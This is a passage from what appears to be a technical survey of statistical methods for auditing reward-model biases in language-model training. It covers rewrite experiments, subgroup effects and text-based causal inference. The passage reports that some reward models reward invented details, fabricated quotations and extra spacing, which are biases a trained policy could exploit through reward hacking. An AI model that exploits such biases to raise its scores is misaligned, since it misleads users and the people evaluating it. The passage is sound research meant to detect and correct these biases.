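The intervals may be too narrow. If the pooling treated three rewrites of one response as independent observations, the usual correlation of about 0.5 between rewriters would make the true intervals about 1.4 times as wide. Six of the seven would still exclude zero. A more serious doubt is that the two sets differ in origin as well as topic, since only one consists of synthetic prompts. The rewriters may also have made longer lists for how-to answers, which divide naturally into steps, than for other answers, in which case part of the gap would come from list length.

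### Triple spaces

The clearest case of opposite effects involves surface flaws in the text. Wang and colleagues automated the search for biases by having a language model propose attributes, scoring rewrites that had them with the reward model, and having another language model suggest variations on the most promising ones. On questions about politics, one line of the search began with spelling errors because a sampled response contained a typo. Spelling errors lowered the score by 0.40 and repeated words lowered it by 0.76, but extra spaces between words raised it. On held-out political questions, putting three spaces between words raised the score by 1.00 to 1.27, depending on the rewriter. A language model acting as judge chose the spaced version only 2% of the time.

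They then measured the effect on all 20 of their prompt topics, ten of which appear here:

| Topic of the prompt | Effect of triple spaces |
|---|---|
| Affirming a conspiracy theory | 2.37 ± 0.24 |
| The assistant's consciousness | 2.31 ± 0.22 |
| Opinions on politics | 1.39 ± 0.31 |
| Medical advice | 1.09 ± 0.31 |
| How-to guide | 0.25 ± 0.31 |
| Interpreting a dream | −0.67 ± 0.37 |
| High-school mathematics | −1.42 ± 0.24 |
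| Python debugging | −2.20 ± 0.25 |
| Explaining a scientific concept | −2.34 ± 0.37 |
| Drafting a workplace email | −3.68 ± 0.43 |

The effect is positive for 13 of the 20 topics and negative for seven. With equal weight on each topic, the average is 0.07. An audit that reported only this average would miss a bonus of more than 2 points for some conversations and a penalty of nearly 4 for emails.

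Wang and colleagues observe that the preference for triple spaces usually appears when the user is conversing and wants plain text. Code and web pages are consistent with this pattern, since spacing matters there and the effect is negative. Scientific explanations are an exception, because they are plain text but the reward model still penalizes triple spaces in them heavily. The topics predict the effect well but do not explain it.

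### When the effect ought to vary

The invented-details result from the same study, a gain of 2.52 ± 0.51, is also conditional, because every prompt in that test asked about something that never happened. The automated search had first found that a made-up quotation from an official or agency raised scores on these prompts by 1.10 to 1.29. In one pair, the original answer said it could not verify whether an update to the game Elden Ring allowed play across platforms, and the rewrite added an invented statement from the developer. Wang and colleagues suspected that the effect was not limited to quotations, so they wrote the more general attribute, invented details, by hand and tested it. They told the rewriters not to change whether the answer refused or complied, because otherwise the gain could have come from turning refusals into answers.

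Specific details are usually welcome when the event is real. A reward model that rewards specificity everywhere might therefore look sensible on most prompts and be at fault only on those where no true details exist. Even a precise estimate of the average effect of specificity over a broad set of prompts would not reveal the fault.

With a good reward model, some attributes should raise the score of some texts and lower the score of others. Fein and colleagues studied hedging in answers to questions from four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. They compared a plain answer with the same answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The ideal ranking, from highest to lowest, is the plain correct answer, the hedged correct answer, the hedged wrong answer and the plain wrong answer, with ties allowed. Hedging should therefore lower the score of a correct answer, or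 leave it unchanged, and raise the score of a wrong one.

If half the answers were correct, an ATE of zero would be consistent with the ideal reward model, with one that ignores hedging, and with one that has both effects backwards. The conditional effects distinguish these three cases. In tests by Fein and colleagues, hedging lowered the scores of both correct and wrong answers. All five reward models scored the plain wrong answer higher than the hedged wrong answer, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was the hedged one.

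Length is harder to judge, because people want different lengths for different tasks. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that raters of summaries and open-ended answers tend to favour thorough explanations, and that some users explicitly ask for detail. A length effect that varies with the prompt may therefore be correct, and removing it can do harm, as in the experiments that *Reward Bias Substitution* cites.

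Grade-school mathematics is a cleaner test because padding a correct solution leaves it correct. Fein and colleagues had a language model expand correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477, then checked how often each reward model still preferred them to a wrong solution of about 184 words. Padding made an older reward model based on DeBERTa choose the correct solution more often, but made several newer ones choose it less often. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and they seem to have overcorrected on these problems. A correction that brings the average length effect to zero over a broad set could still leave a penalty on long solutions in mathematics.

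### Corrections that work on one dataset and not another

*BiasReducer* offers indirect evidence of the same kind of variation. It estimates the direction in which a reward model's internal representation varies with an attribute, then reduces that direction's weight in the final score. It makes one edit per attribute from a single source dataset, so the same edit can be tested on several benchmarks. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the sycophancy edit was applied across the benchmarks.

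| Reward model | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-8B | +10.95 | +11.50 | +3.07 |
| GRM-3B | +4.04 | +8.50 | +6.64 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +4.42 | +6.05 | +1.29 |
| InternLM2-7B | +0.94 | +0.30 | −0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.68 | −1.30 | −1.35 |

For Qwen3-1.7B, the method selects the sycophancy edit on RM-Bench-Hard. On Arena-StyleConflict it selects length instead, and the gain rises from 6.05 points to 16.35. Averaged over the five reward models, choosing a single edit for each dataset gained 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points on the three benchmarks, while using whichever edit had looked best on the source data gained 6.6, 10.1 and 1.0. The fixed choice was slightly better on RM-Bench-Hard.

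Accuracy depends on what people preferred as well as on what the reward model rewards, so these gains are not conditional effects. Arena-StyleConflict contains only pairs in which one response is at least 1.3 times as long as the other, has at least as much formatting, and lost the human vote. Weakening a preference for length will almost certainly raise accuracy on those pairs. The same edit would probably lower accuracy on a benchmark where such responses won the vote, even if an extra hundred words had the same effect on the score in both benchmarks.

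The results within RM-Bench-Hard come closer to a fair comparison because each reward model uses the same edited weights in all four subject areas. With several edits combined, average accuracy rose by 18.7 points in chat, 11.3 in code, 7.1 in mathematics and 5.1 in safety. Safety started at 84.7%, so it had the least room to improve, and the edits removed a larger share of the errors there than in chat. For InternLM2-7B, the edits raised accuracy by 20.8 points in chat and lowered it by 0.9 points in mathematics.

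### Real variation and rewrite noise

An auditor who has chosen the kinds in advance can estimate a conditional effect without a new method, by averaging the score differences within each kind and computing an interval for each average. These estimates are less precise than the overall average. If the 512 broad prompts were spread evenly over 20 topics, each topic would have about 26, and the interval for lists would widen from ±0.14 to roughly ±0.63.

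It is tempting to skip the kinds and look at the spread of the individual differences. If a list raises the score of some responses by 4 and lowers the score of others by 3, the effect seems to vary a lot. But each difference also contains rewrite error. If D is the measured difference for a response, τ its true effect and e an error unrelated to τ, then

Var(D) = Var(τ) + Var(e).

Suppose that lists raise the score of every response by exactly 0.5, and that the measurement errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. About 40% of the measured differences will be negative, so an auditor could wrongly report that lists lower the score of two in five responses.

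To separate the two sources, the auditor needs at least two independent measurements of each response. The errors then differ between measurements while the true effect stays the same, so the covariance between the measurements, taken across responses, estimates Var(τ). If the measured differences have a variance of 4 and the covariance is 1, the true effects have a standard deviation of 1, and three quarters of the variance is noise. If the true effects are also normally distributed with a mean of 0.5, lists really hurt about 31% of responses. Averaging four measurements per response reduces the noise variance from 3 to 0.75, but the averages still vary more than the true effects.

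Wang and colleagues have data of nearly this form, because three models rewrote each response. If the rewriters' errors were independent, the correlations of 0.51 to 0.53 between rewriters would mean that about half the variance was real. The errors are probably not independent, because the unrewritten original usually served as the version without the attribute, and all three differences for a response then subtract the same score. If the original has a typo and every rewriter corrects it, all three differences rise together, and the covariance includes the correction as if it were variation in the effect. The correlations also cover many attributes, so they partly reflect differences between the attributes' average effects.

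Using fresh rewrites on both sides of every comparison removes the shared score, but not an error that the rewriter repeats each time it rewrites the same response. If the rewriter always invents a fact when it adds a list to a particular response, more repetitions will make that error look more like a real effect.

Different rewriters can also produce different average effects, even apart from noise. In answers about TikTok content, the three rewriters gave average effects of 6.37, 0.27 and 0.99 for using long bullets, with intervals of less than ±0.9. These gaps are as large as many of the gaps between topics. An auditor should therefore compare topics separately for each rewriter, and check whether the rewriter changed the attribute by a similar amount in each topic.

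### Sorting responses by their own scores

An auditor might ask whether an attribute helps weak responses more than strong ones. Fitting a line to the score differences plotted against the originals' rewards tends to produce a nonzero slope even when the effect is the same for every response, because each difference is calculated using the original's reward.

Suppose two answers without lists each get 2 points for qualities that a rewrite preserves. Incidental features, such as word choice, add 1 point to the first answer's score and subtract 1 from the second's, so the answers score 3 and 1. Adding a list would by itself raise either score by 0.5. The rewriter adds the list but also replaces the incidental features with typical ones that add nothing, so both rewrites score 2.5.

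| | Original | Rewrite | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a list, stronger answer | 3.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Adding a list, weaker answer | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Removing a list, stronger answer | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Removing a list, weaker answer | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Adding lists to answers makes lists seem to help weak answers and harm strong ones. Removing lists from otherwise identical answers makes them seem to do the opposite. Both patterns come from regression to the mean, which also favours *RewardExplainer*'s tests of higher- and lower-scored responses.

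In a larger set, write q for lasting quality and u for the incidental features that the rewriter replaces. If the two are unrelated and the effect is constant, the fitted slope for adding rewrites is

slope = −Var(u) / [Var(q) + Var(u)],

and for removing rewrites it has the same size with a positive sign. If q has a variance of 3 and u a variance of 1, the slopes are −0.25 and +0.25. A pair of slopes with opposite signs is therefore a warning.

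The auditor can avoid the problem by measuring quality another way, such as with human ratings. Another option is to keep the original's reward on the horizontal axis but plot the reward difference between two fresh rewrites on the vertical axis, as in the same-value control. The original's incidental features then affect only the horizontal axis. A constant effect will give a slope of zero, but a real slope will be too shallow because it is multiplied by Var(q) / [Var(q) + Var(u)], which is 0.75 here.

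Fein and colleagues also found that after they removed the internal direction associated with hedging, the reward models preferred plain answers on questions where they had ranked the plain answers correctly, and hedged answers where they had ranked them wrongly. We would hope to see this pattern in a reward model that can detect when its rankings are unreliable. But the plain answers' scores both determine which group a question falls into and enter the comparison, so some of the pattern could arise without that ability.

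### Searching for subgroups

With enough topics, some will show an effect by chance. If an attribute has no effect anywhere and an auditor runs independent tests on 20 topics at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The largest topic estimate tends to be too high, because a topic is more likely to rank first if random error has raised its estimate.

The standard remedy is to search for attributes in one part of the data and measure them in another, as Egami and colleagues recommend. Wang and colleagues used three parts. They searched on training prompts, then checked the surviving attributes on validation prompts with all three rewriters. At that stage they applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of attributes tested. After removing duplicates and attributes that people would not mind, they measured the remaining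 17 candidates, from seven topics, again on unseen test prompts.

The final test required evidence from at least two of the three rewriters. To pass, an attribute's second-smallest p-value of the three, doubled and then multiplied by 17, had to be below 0.01. Thirteen of the 17 attributes still raised the reward significantly, and ten of those also passed the matching test that the judge disliked the attribute. The four that failed on reward were not necessarily flukes, since the final test was stricter than the validation. Long bullets failed despite the effect of 6.37 with one rewriter, because the other two rewriters gave little evidence of an effect.

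Passing such a test shows that an effect exists but doesn't settle its size. For example, the attribute "encouraging a believer in a conspiracy theory to gather evidence" passed with average effects of 1.73, 2.08 and −0.17.

The triple-space effect varies across topics much more than testing many topics would produce by chance. A Bonferroni correction for 20 topics makes each interval about 1.5 times as wide, and 17 of the 20 intervals still exclude zero, with ten effects positive and seven negative.

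An auditor without a list of topics can use a statistical model to find them. The auditor trains the model on half the data to predict the score difference from features of the prompt, then sorts the other half by predicted effect and compares the average measured effect in the top and bottom groups. If the predictions reflect only noise, the groups should have about the same average. The features should not include the original's reward, or the false slope will be mistaken for a real difference in effect.

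Small samples can lead to the wrong choice of attribute even without a significance test. With 25 response pairs from each part of JudgeBiasBench, *BiasReducer* picked the same attribute to edit as it did with the full data 78% of the time, rising to 97% with 200 pairs. For GRM-8B, even 100 pairs gave the same choice only 66% of the time.

### When the rewriter changes what the effect depends on

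An effect can also depend on features that the rewriter alters, such as spelling. Rewriting twice then recovers a real effect, but for the rewritten text rather than the original.

Theorem 4.1 avoids this case by assuming that the reward is additive, so that typos contribute the same amount with or without the attribute. Suppose instead that a reward model values lists in tidy text and hardly notices them in sloppy text:

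| | Clean text | Text with typos |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| List | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Effect of a list | 2.0 | 0.5 |

An auditor has 100 answers with lists, 60 of which contain typos. The true ATT is

0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1.

The rewriter removes the list and always corrects the typos. With one rewrite, a clean answer falls from 5.0 to 3.0, an effect of 2.0. An answer with typos rises from 1.5 to 3.0, an apparent effect of −1.5. The average is

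0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × (−1.5) = −0.1.

With two rewrites, the auditor compares a clean text that has a list with a clean text that has none. The result is 5.0 − 3.0 = 2.0 for every answer. The same-value control also gives 2.0, because both of its rewrites are clean. Rewriting once makes lists appear to have no effect, while rewriting twice gives an estimate nearly double their true effect. Neither error shrinks as the sample grows.

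The proof by Reber and colleagues shows where the 2.0 comes from. Let v stand for the original's alterable features, such as its typos, and ξ for those features as the rewriter leaves them. The effect for the original response is

R(x, Y(1, z, v)) − R(x, Y(0, z, v)),

where z is everything the rewriter never touches. Before the proof uses additivity, the expected difference between the two rewrites is

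E[R(x, Y(1, z, ξ))] − E[R(x, Y(0, z, ξ))],

which averages over the rewriter's habits and no longer contains v. Additivity makes the two expressions equal. Without it, double rewriting estimates the effect of the attribute in text as the rewriter writes it. If the rewriter left typos in 20% of its texts, whichever way it was rewriting, the estimate here would be 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7.

The experiment with typos and first letters could not have revealed this, because starting with a vowel should have no effect whether or not the text has typos. Reber and colleagues say they expected no interaction between typos and first letters.

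Double rewriting also hides variation in the effect. An auditor who suspected that lists matter less in sloppy answers might compare the 40 clean answers with the 60 misspelled ones, but would find an effect of 2.0 in both groups because the rewriter corrects the misspelled answers before the reward model scores them.

When a program can restore the altered feature, the auditor can test for an interaction directly. After rewriting, the program adds typos to both versions at the original's rate, and the auditor scores them again with the reward model. Here the scores would be 1.5 and 1.0, which recovers the effect of 0.5 for the misspelled answers and the ATT of 1.1 for the whole set. Tone and level of detail are harder to restore, so the auditor has to rely on instructions, such as the one Wang and colleagues gave their rewriters to leave the original's mistakes alone, and check how often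 the rewriters followed them.

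## Natural and isolated effects, and estimating them without rewriting

If a rewriter corrects every typo, the auditor measures a list's effect on the reward score in tidy text, which may be larger or smaller than its effect in sloppy text. An attribute's effect can depend on everything else in the response, so an average effect is always an average over some distribution of the rest of the text. That distribution matters whether auditors rewrite responses or only compare existing ones.

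### Two effects of the same attribute

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, distinguish two effects that wording can have on readers. For example, funny film scripts tend to be more optimistic than other scripts. The natural effect of humour compares funny and unfunny scripts as they occur, so it includes the effect of the extra optimism. The isolated effect is the effect of humour alone, averaged over the same distribution of the rest of the script with and without humour.

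For a reward model, let c stand for the prompt and everything in the response except the attribute, and let R(w, c) be the score with the attribute (w = 1) or without it (w = 0). Then

natural effect = E[R(1, c) | W = 1] − E[R(0, c) | W = 0],

isolated effect = E[R(1, c) − R(0, c)], with c drawn from P*.

The auditor chooses the target distribution P*. For the natural effect, c may be distributed differently in responses with the attribute than in those without it. The naive comparison estimates this effect directly. In the earlier example of candidates' biographies, the natural effect of a legal background was 4 points and the isolated effect was 2, because lawyers' biographies mentioned degrees more often.

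The natural effect also includes more than the total effect of adding an attribute. For citations, it includes the extra words and the formal tone that often accompanies citations in ordinary writing.

Lin and colleagues give a practical reason to separate natural and isolated effects. Machine-written texts with factual errors may also contain inflammatory language, and someone who knows only the natural effect of the errors on readers cannot tell whether to fix the errors or the language. Similarly, if length has a large natural effect on a reward model's scores but a small isolated effect, removing the preference for length itself would do little to stop long responses from scoring higher.

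An isolated effect makes sense only if the rest of the text can stay fixed, a condition Nakamura and Imai (2026) call separability in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*. For example, a writer can add a sentence about an American commitment to Hong Kong without changing the surrounding sentences. Changing a passage's ideological orientation, however, also requires changing its rhetoric and framing, so Nakamura and Imai count those changes as part of the treatment. Separability therefore requires that every kind of surrounding text be possible both with and without the attribute. The attribute "contains a list" meets this requirement for most answers, but "helpful" does not if c includes the facts that make an answer helpful.

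### The target distribution

Lin and colleagues name the effect for two choices of P*. It is the isolated average treatment effect when P* is the distribution of c in the whole corpus, and the isolated average treatment effect on the treated when P* is the distribution of c among texts that have the attribute. For a reward model, these are the ATE and the ATT, because Y(1) and Y(0) share the same c and averaging over responses averages over their values of c. Similarly, the distribution among texts without the attribute gives the ATU.

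The invented list example has all four quantities, if we treat the kind of question as the only other feature that matters:

| Distribution of the rest of the text | Quantity | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Different for answers with and without lists | Natural effect | 2.6 |
| All 100 answers | Isolated effect (ATE) | 0.5 |
| Answers with lists | Isolated effect (ATT) | 1.4 |
| Answers without lists | Isolated effect (ATU) | −0.4 |

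When the reward is not additive, double rewriting estimates an isolated effect. The rewriter replaces some features of c, such as spelling, with its own, so the effect's target distribution includes the rewriter's typical spelling.

Researchers who use conjoint experiments face a similar choice. In these surveys, respondents compare profiles, such as those of political candidates, whose characteristics the researcher has randomized. The usual estimand is the average marginal component effect, the effect of one characteristic averaged over the others. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, point out that this effect depends on the distribution of the other characteristics, and that most experiments give every profile equal weight. Nearly 90% do so, according to a Healthcare Economist blog post about the paper, of the same title (2025).

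One of their examples is the effect of a candidate being a woman, averaged over party and policy. Suppose it is +6 points for candidates of one party and −2 for those of the other. With equal weights the average is +2. If 80% of real candidates belong to the other party, the average over real candidates is

0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.4.

An auditor who builds a benchmark with equal numbers of every combination of attributes also chooses equal weights, often without intending to. The resulting effect is correct for the benchmark but may have the wrong sign for the responses people receive.

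### Moving an estimate to another corpus

Importance weights can move an estimate from one distribution to another. Write P(c) for the distribution of c in the corpus at hand and π(c) for the probability that a response with those other features has the attribute. The weights are

P*(c) / [P(c) × π(c)] for responses with the attribute,

P*(c) / [P(c) × (1 − π(c))] for responses without it.

The ratio P*(c)/P(c) makes the corpus resemble the target. Dividing by π(c) or 1 − π(c) gives more weight to rarer cases, such as how-to answers without lists, so both groups have the same mixture of questions.

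In the list example, 80% of the how-to answers and 20% of the opinions have lists. Suppose the auditor wants the effect for another chatbot, 90% of whose answers are to how-to questions:

| | Answers | Reward | Weight for this corpus | Weight for the other chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How-to, list | 40 | 5 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| How-to, no list | 10 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Opinion, list | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
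| Opinion, no list | 40 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

For each group, the auditor adds up the weighted rewards and divides by 100, the number of answers in the corpus. With the weights for this corpus, the difference between the groups is 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5, the ATE. With the other weights, it is 4.5 − 2.8 = 1.7, which matches 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1). The auditor needed no rewrites and no scores from the other chatbot.

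In real text, c has too many values to estimate π(c) and P*(c)/P(c) by counting. Lin and colleagues instead train one classifier to predict the attribute from the rest of the text, which estimates π(c), and another to predict which corpus a text came from. The ratio P*(c)/P(c) is the odds that a text with a given c came from the target corpus, multiplied by the number of texts in the original corpus and divided by the number in the target.

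They combine the weights with a model that predicts the outcome from the attribute and the rest of the text. The estimate is the model's average predicted effect over the target, plus a weighted average of the model's errors. This estimator is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the weights or the outcome model is correct.

An auditor who already has rewrites needs only the ratio. Weighting the measured effects of the how-to answers by 1.8 and those of the opinions by 0.2 also gives 1.7. Reweighting is useful if the rewrites were expensive or if people checked them by hand.

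Weighting cannot supply texts that the corpus lacks. If the other chatbot also writes poems, no weighting of how-to answers and opinions will show what a list does to a poem. Large weights also make an estimate sensitive to a few texts. In the last column, ten how-to answers without lists carry 90% of their group's total weight, so one odd answer could change the result considerably.

### Why adjusting for the whole text fails

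The calculation was easy because only the kind of question mattered and we knew what it was. With ordinary labelled responses, the auditor doesn't know which other features affect the score. A natural solution is to adjust for the whole text, usually through an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent the text.

Adjusting for the text is difficult because the text contains the attribute. Neubrander and colleagues give the example of product reviews. An embedding should record whether a review is of a book or a film, since the product may affect both the sentiment and the sales. But it will also record "loved" or "hated", and those words define the sentiment. Given the full embedding, π(c) is therefore close to 0 or 1 for almost every review. No negative review has the same embedding as a positive one, so adjusting for the embedding leaves no reviews to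 compare.

Neubrander and colleagues prove a bound on how bad this gets. Let r be the lowest error rate with which any classifier could predict the attribute from the representation. Then for any α between 0 and 0.5,

share of texts with a probability between α and 1 − α ≤ r / α.

For a text whose probability lies in that range, even the best guess is wrong with probability at least α. If a share s of all texts lies in the range, those texts contribute at least s × α to the error rate, so s × α cannot exceed r.

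If the best possible classifier is wrong 1% of the time and α = 0.1, at most 10% of texts have probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. For the other 90% or more, one value of the attribute is rare or absent among comparable texts. For example, if 99% of responses of some kind have lists, one without a list would get a weight of 100. Auditors can check for this problem with any classifier they have, because its true error rate is at least as high as the best classifier's.

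A good representation can still predict the attribute well. In the invented example, the kind of question predicts lists with 20% error, and the adjustment needs that information. A representation with 1% error would be detecting the lists themselves, while one with 40% error would be missing some of the confounding. In a real corpus nobody knows the right error rate, so the auditor cannot judge the representation by its predictive accuracy alone.

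*A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text* (Tierney, Katta and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem when the experiment is designed, by selecting or constructing texts in which the attribute is unrelated to the other features. This requires control over the texts, which an auditor with a fixed set of labelled responses does not have.

### Hiding or erasing the attribute

Masking removes the words that define the attribute before a model learns to represent the text. "I loved this book" and "I hated this book" then become the same text, while the word "book" remains available for adjustment. Neubrander and colleagues prove that masking preserves overlap if the masked text reveals nothing about the attribute beyond what the confounders reveal.

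They tested it in 1,000 simulations with documents made of topics, each with its own typical words. The true effect was 0.5, and the estimates below used weighting:

| Adjustment | Bias | Texts with probabilities outside 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None (naive comparison) | 0.110 | Not applicable |
| All topics | 0.090 | 99.98% |
| All topics, attribute erased afterwards | 0.110 | 0.02% |
| Topics learned after deleting the defining words | 0.009 | 1.7% |

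The third row uses LEACE, which removes from a representation everything that linearly predicts the attribute. Because this also erased the confounders, the estimate has almost perfect overlap but exactly the same bias as the naive comparison. Good overlap is therefore necessary, but it is little evidence that an estimate is unbiased.

Deleting words can destroy context that a language model needs, so one method instead replaces the defining words, such as "loved" for positive reviews, with a placeholder during training. It then applies the trained model to the original text, because the placeholder would reveal the attribute if only positive reviews contained a defining word. A model that never saw "loved" in training may not have learned to treat it as a signal.

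They compared this approach with two existing methods on about 13,500 Amazon reviews, using simulated outcomes. These are the results for a continuous outcome, with weaker and stronger confounding:

| Method | Bias, weaker | Bias, stronger | Texts with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive comparison | 0.61 | 1.06 | Not applicable |
| Pryzant and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.78 | Not estimated |
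| Gui and Veitch, probabilities capped | 0.14 | 0.16 | 2.9% and 5.5% |
| Masking | −0.04 | −0.07 | 87.0% and 87.9% |

Masking did less well with a yes-or-no outcome and strong confounding, where it reduced the bias from 0.235 to 0.100. The test also favours masking, because Neubrander and colleagues extracted the simulated confounders from the masked text, so no confounder could be visible only in the masked words.

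For real complaints to financial companies, the naive estimate of hedging's effect on the chance of a timely response was −3.3 percentage points. Masking gave −0.6, with a 95% interval from −3.5 to 2.3, while the method of Pryzant and colleagues gave −2.2, with an interval that excluded zero. The true effect is unknown, so the disagreement shows only that the choice of method can determine whether an audit reports a finding.

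An auditor could easily mask list markers or stock flattery, but a row of short parallel phrases may still look like a list without its bullets. An attribute such as helpfulness has no set of words to mask.

Feldman and colleagues remove the attribute from the finished embedding by predicting each number in the embedding from the attribute and subtracting the prediction, a procedure called residualization. Alternatively, they drop the embedding's first principal component, the direction in which the texts vary most. In their data, this component held much of the information about the attribute. Full embeddings predicted the attribute almost perfectly, and both procedures reduced that accuracy.

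They also bound the remaining bias by 2Lδ, where δ measures how much the other features still differ between the two groups after adjustment, and L is how quickly the outcome can change with those features. Their proof gives the tighter bound Lδ, but δ is unknown in real data.

For an attribute with two values, predicting a number in the embedding from the attribute gives the mean of each group, so subtracting the prediction sets both means to zero. This can erase the confounding information along with the attribute. Suppose one number is 1 for how-to answers and 0 for opinions, with a mean of 0.8 among answers with lists and 0.2 among the others. Adjusting linearly for this number after the subtraction gives an effect of 2.6, the same as the naive comparison, and LEACE failed in the same way.

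Feldman and colleagues reduce the risk by generating texts for both groups from the same starting texts, which balances features such as topic. Off-target changes made by the steering could still differ between the groups on average, and subtracting the group means would remove that difference from the embeddings, so the adjustment could not account for it. Their simulations show large reductions in bias but could not have revealed this problem, because the simulated outcomes were built from the residualized embeddings and so could not depend on anything the procedure had removed.

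### Adjusting for two predicted scores

Gui and Veitch observe that an adjustment needs only the features that matter for the outcome. They therefore train a language model to predict each text's expected outcome with the attribute and without it, then estimate the probability of the attribute from those two predictions alone.

In the list example, the correct predictions are 5 and 3 for every how-to answer, and 0 and 1 for every opinion. You can tell the kind of question from the pair, but not whether the answer has a list. The estimated probabilities are therefore the correct 0.8 and 0.2, and overlap holds.

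The predictions are hard to learn because the part of the model that predicts scores without a list learns only from answers that have none, but must then predict scores for answers that do have lists. If traces of the list affect those predictions, the pair of predictions still reveals whether the answer has a list. This probably explains the low overlap in the comparison by Neubrander and colleagues.

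In Gui and Veitch's own simulations, with true effects of 0 or 1, their method's average bias ranged from 0.002 to 0.114 across eight settings. Averaging the difference between the two predictions, as Pryzant and colleagues do, gave a bias of 0.076 to 0.563. This simpler method did better in one setting, which had little noise, little confounding and no effect. The simpler method's 95% intervals contained the true effect at most 2% of the time. The new method's intervals contained it far more often, but still less than 95% of the time, so an auditor can't rely on the error bars from either method.

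### How much could the representation have missed?

Lin and colleagues accept that any representation leaves something out, and bound the bias that results. Let σ² be the mean squared error with which the outcome model predicts the score, and let ν² be the mean of the squared importance weights. Then

|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D.

The analyst chooses C_Y, which expresses how much the omitted features would improve the predictions of the score, and C_D, which expresses how much they would change the weights. Lin and colleagues call σ² the fidelity metric and ν² the overlap metric, and smaller is better for both.

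A richer representation usually lowers σ and raises ν. Suppose two representations give the same estimate of 0.5 for the ATE:

| | σ | π(c) | ν | σ × ν | Largest bias if C_Y × C_D = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse representation | 1.0 | 0.8 or 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Rich representation | 0.5 | 0.99 or 0.01 | 10 | 5.0 | 0.50 |

The rich representation halves the prediction error, but its weights are so extreme that the bound still doubles. Lin and colleagues call the estimate divided by σ × ν the robustness value. It is the value of C_Y × C_D at which the bias could cancel the whole effect, and here it is 0.2 for the coarse representation and 0.1 for the rich one.

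In their tests on Amazon reviews with simulated votes, adding more word categories to the representation lowered σ², raised ν² and brought the estimates closer to the truth. Overlap was good enough there for the extra detail to help. A harder test used Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, for which a clinical trial supplied the true difference. Every representation gave a 95% interval that contained both the trial's result and zero. One rich embedding, MPNet, had a far larger ν² than the others. Reducing it to 200 dimensions moved its estimate from outside the trial's confidence interval to inside it.

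To judge what values of C_Y and C_D are plausible, they deliberately left out information known to matter and measured the loss. Hiding the drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss" had the largest effect, but the lower bound on the estimate stayed positive. That bound accounts only for bias from omitted features, and sampling error was large enough for the interval to include zero.

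### Trimming and reweighting change the estimand

Analysts often deal with poor overlap by dropping texts whose estimated probabilities are extreme. Suppose the list example also had 20 recipes, all with lists, and that a list adds 4 points to a recipe. The ATE over the 120 answers is

(50 × 2 + 50 × (−1) + 20 × 4) / 120 = 1.08.

Every recipe has a list, so we cannot estimate from the labelled responses how much a list adds to a recipe's score. Trimming drops the recipes and gives an estimate of 0.5, which is a correct ATE for the other 100 answers but less than half the effect in the full set. An auditor who trims should say which kinds of response the estimate no longer covers.

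Another common method keeps every text but weights each one by π(c) × (1 − π(c)), so that kinds of text in which the attribute is neither rare nor universal count the most. Suppose half the answers are how-to answers, and 90% of those and 50% of the opinions have lists. The weights are then 0.09 and 0.25, and the average effect is

(0.09 × 2 + 0.25 × (−1)) / 0.34 = −0.21,

although the ATE is 0.5. Capping extreme probabilities, by contrast, leaves the intended estimand alone but biases the estimate, because the weights no longer balance the two groups.

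The choice of average also affects how much overlap the auditor needs. The ATT requires comparable texts without the attribute for every text that has it, but not the reverse. Lin and colleagues estimated the ATT for the weight-loss posts partly for this reason. In the recipe example, the auditor can't estimate the ATT but can still estimate the ATU, which is −0.4, because all the answers without lists are how-to answers or opinions.

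Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, define the effect so that overlap holds by design. They compare two distributions of texts, one shifted towards a feature and one shifted away from it. Each text gets a score strictly between 0 and 1 for how strongly it shows the feature. For formality, the score could be the share of raters who would call the text formal.

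Suppose three replies to one prompt have formality scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and rewards of 4, 3 and 1. Weighting the rewards by formality gives an average of 3.47, and weighting them by one minus formality gives 1.87, a difference of 1.6 points. This calculation uses only existing replies. But it reweights whole replies, so if the formal ones are also more accurate, their accuracy contributes to the 1.6. The result is closer to the natural effect of formality among replies to the same prompt than to its isolated effect.

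Wibisono and Wang use such shifts to search for the feature with the largest effect. In their main example, an instructor writing a course description wants to know which of its features would raise enrolment. They limit the search to features the writer could change, such as style, and exclude the topic because the course determines it. This keeps the topic out of the effect but does not separate the effects of different aspects of style.

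### What a callable reward model makes easier

Researchers developed most of these methods for human readers, whose responses are noisy and who cannot read a second version of a text as if they had never seen the first. Readers may also choose what to read, so researchers need to assign texts at random. A reward model's score depends only on the prompt and the response, which rules out confounding from anything else, and scoring one version does not affect the score of another.

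A reward model can also score new texts, so an auditor can remove the lists from the 20 recipes and estimate an effect that could not be estimated from the original answers. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* likewise presents rewriting as a way to estimate effects when one of the two groups is missing from the data.

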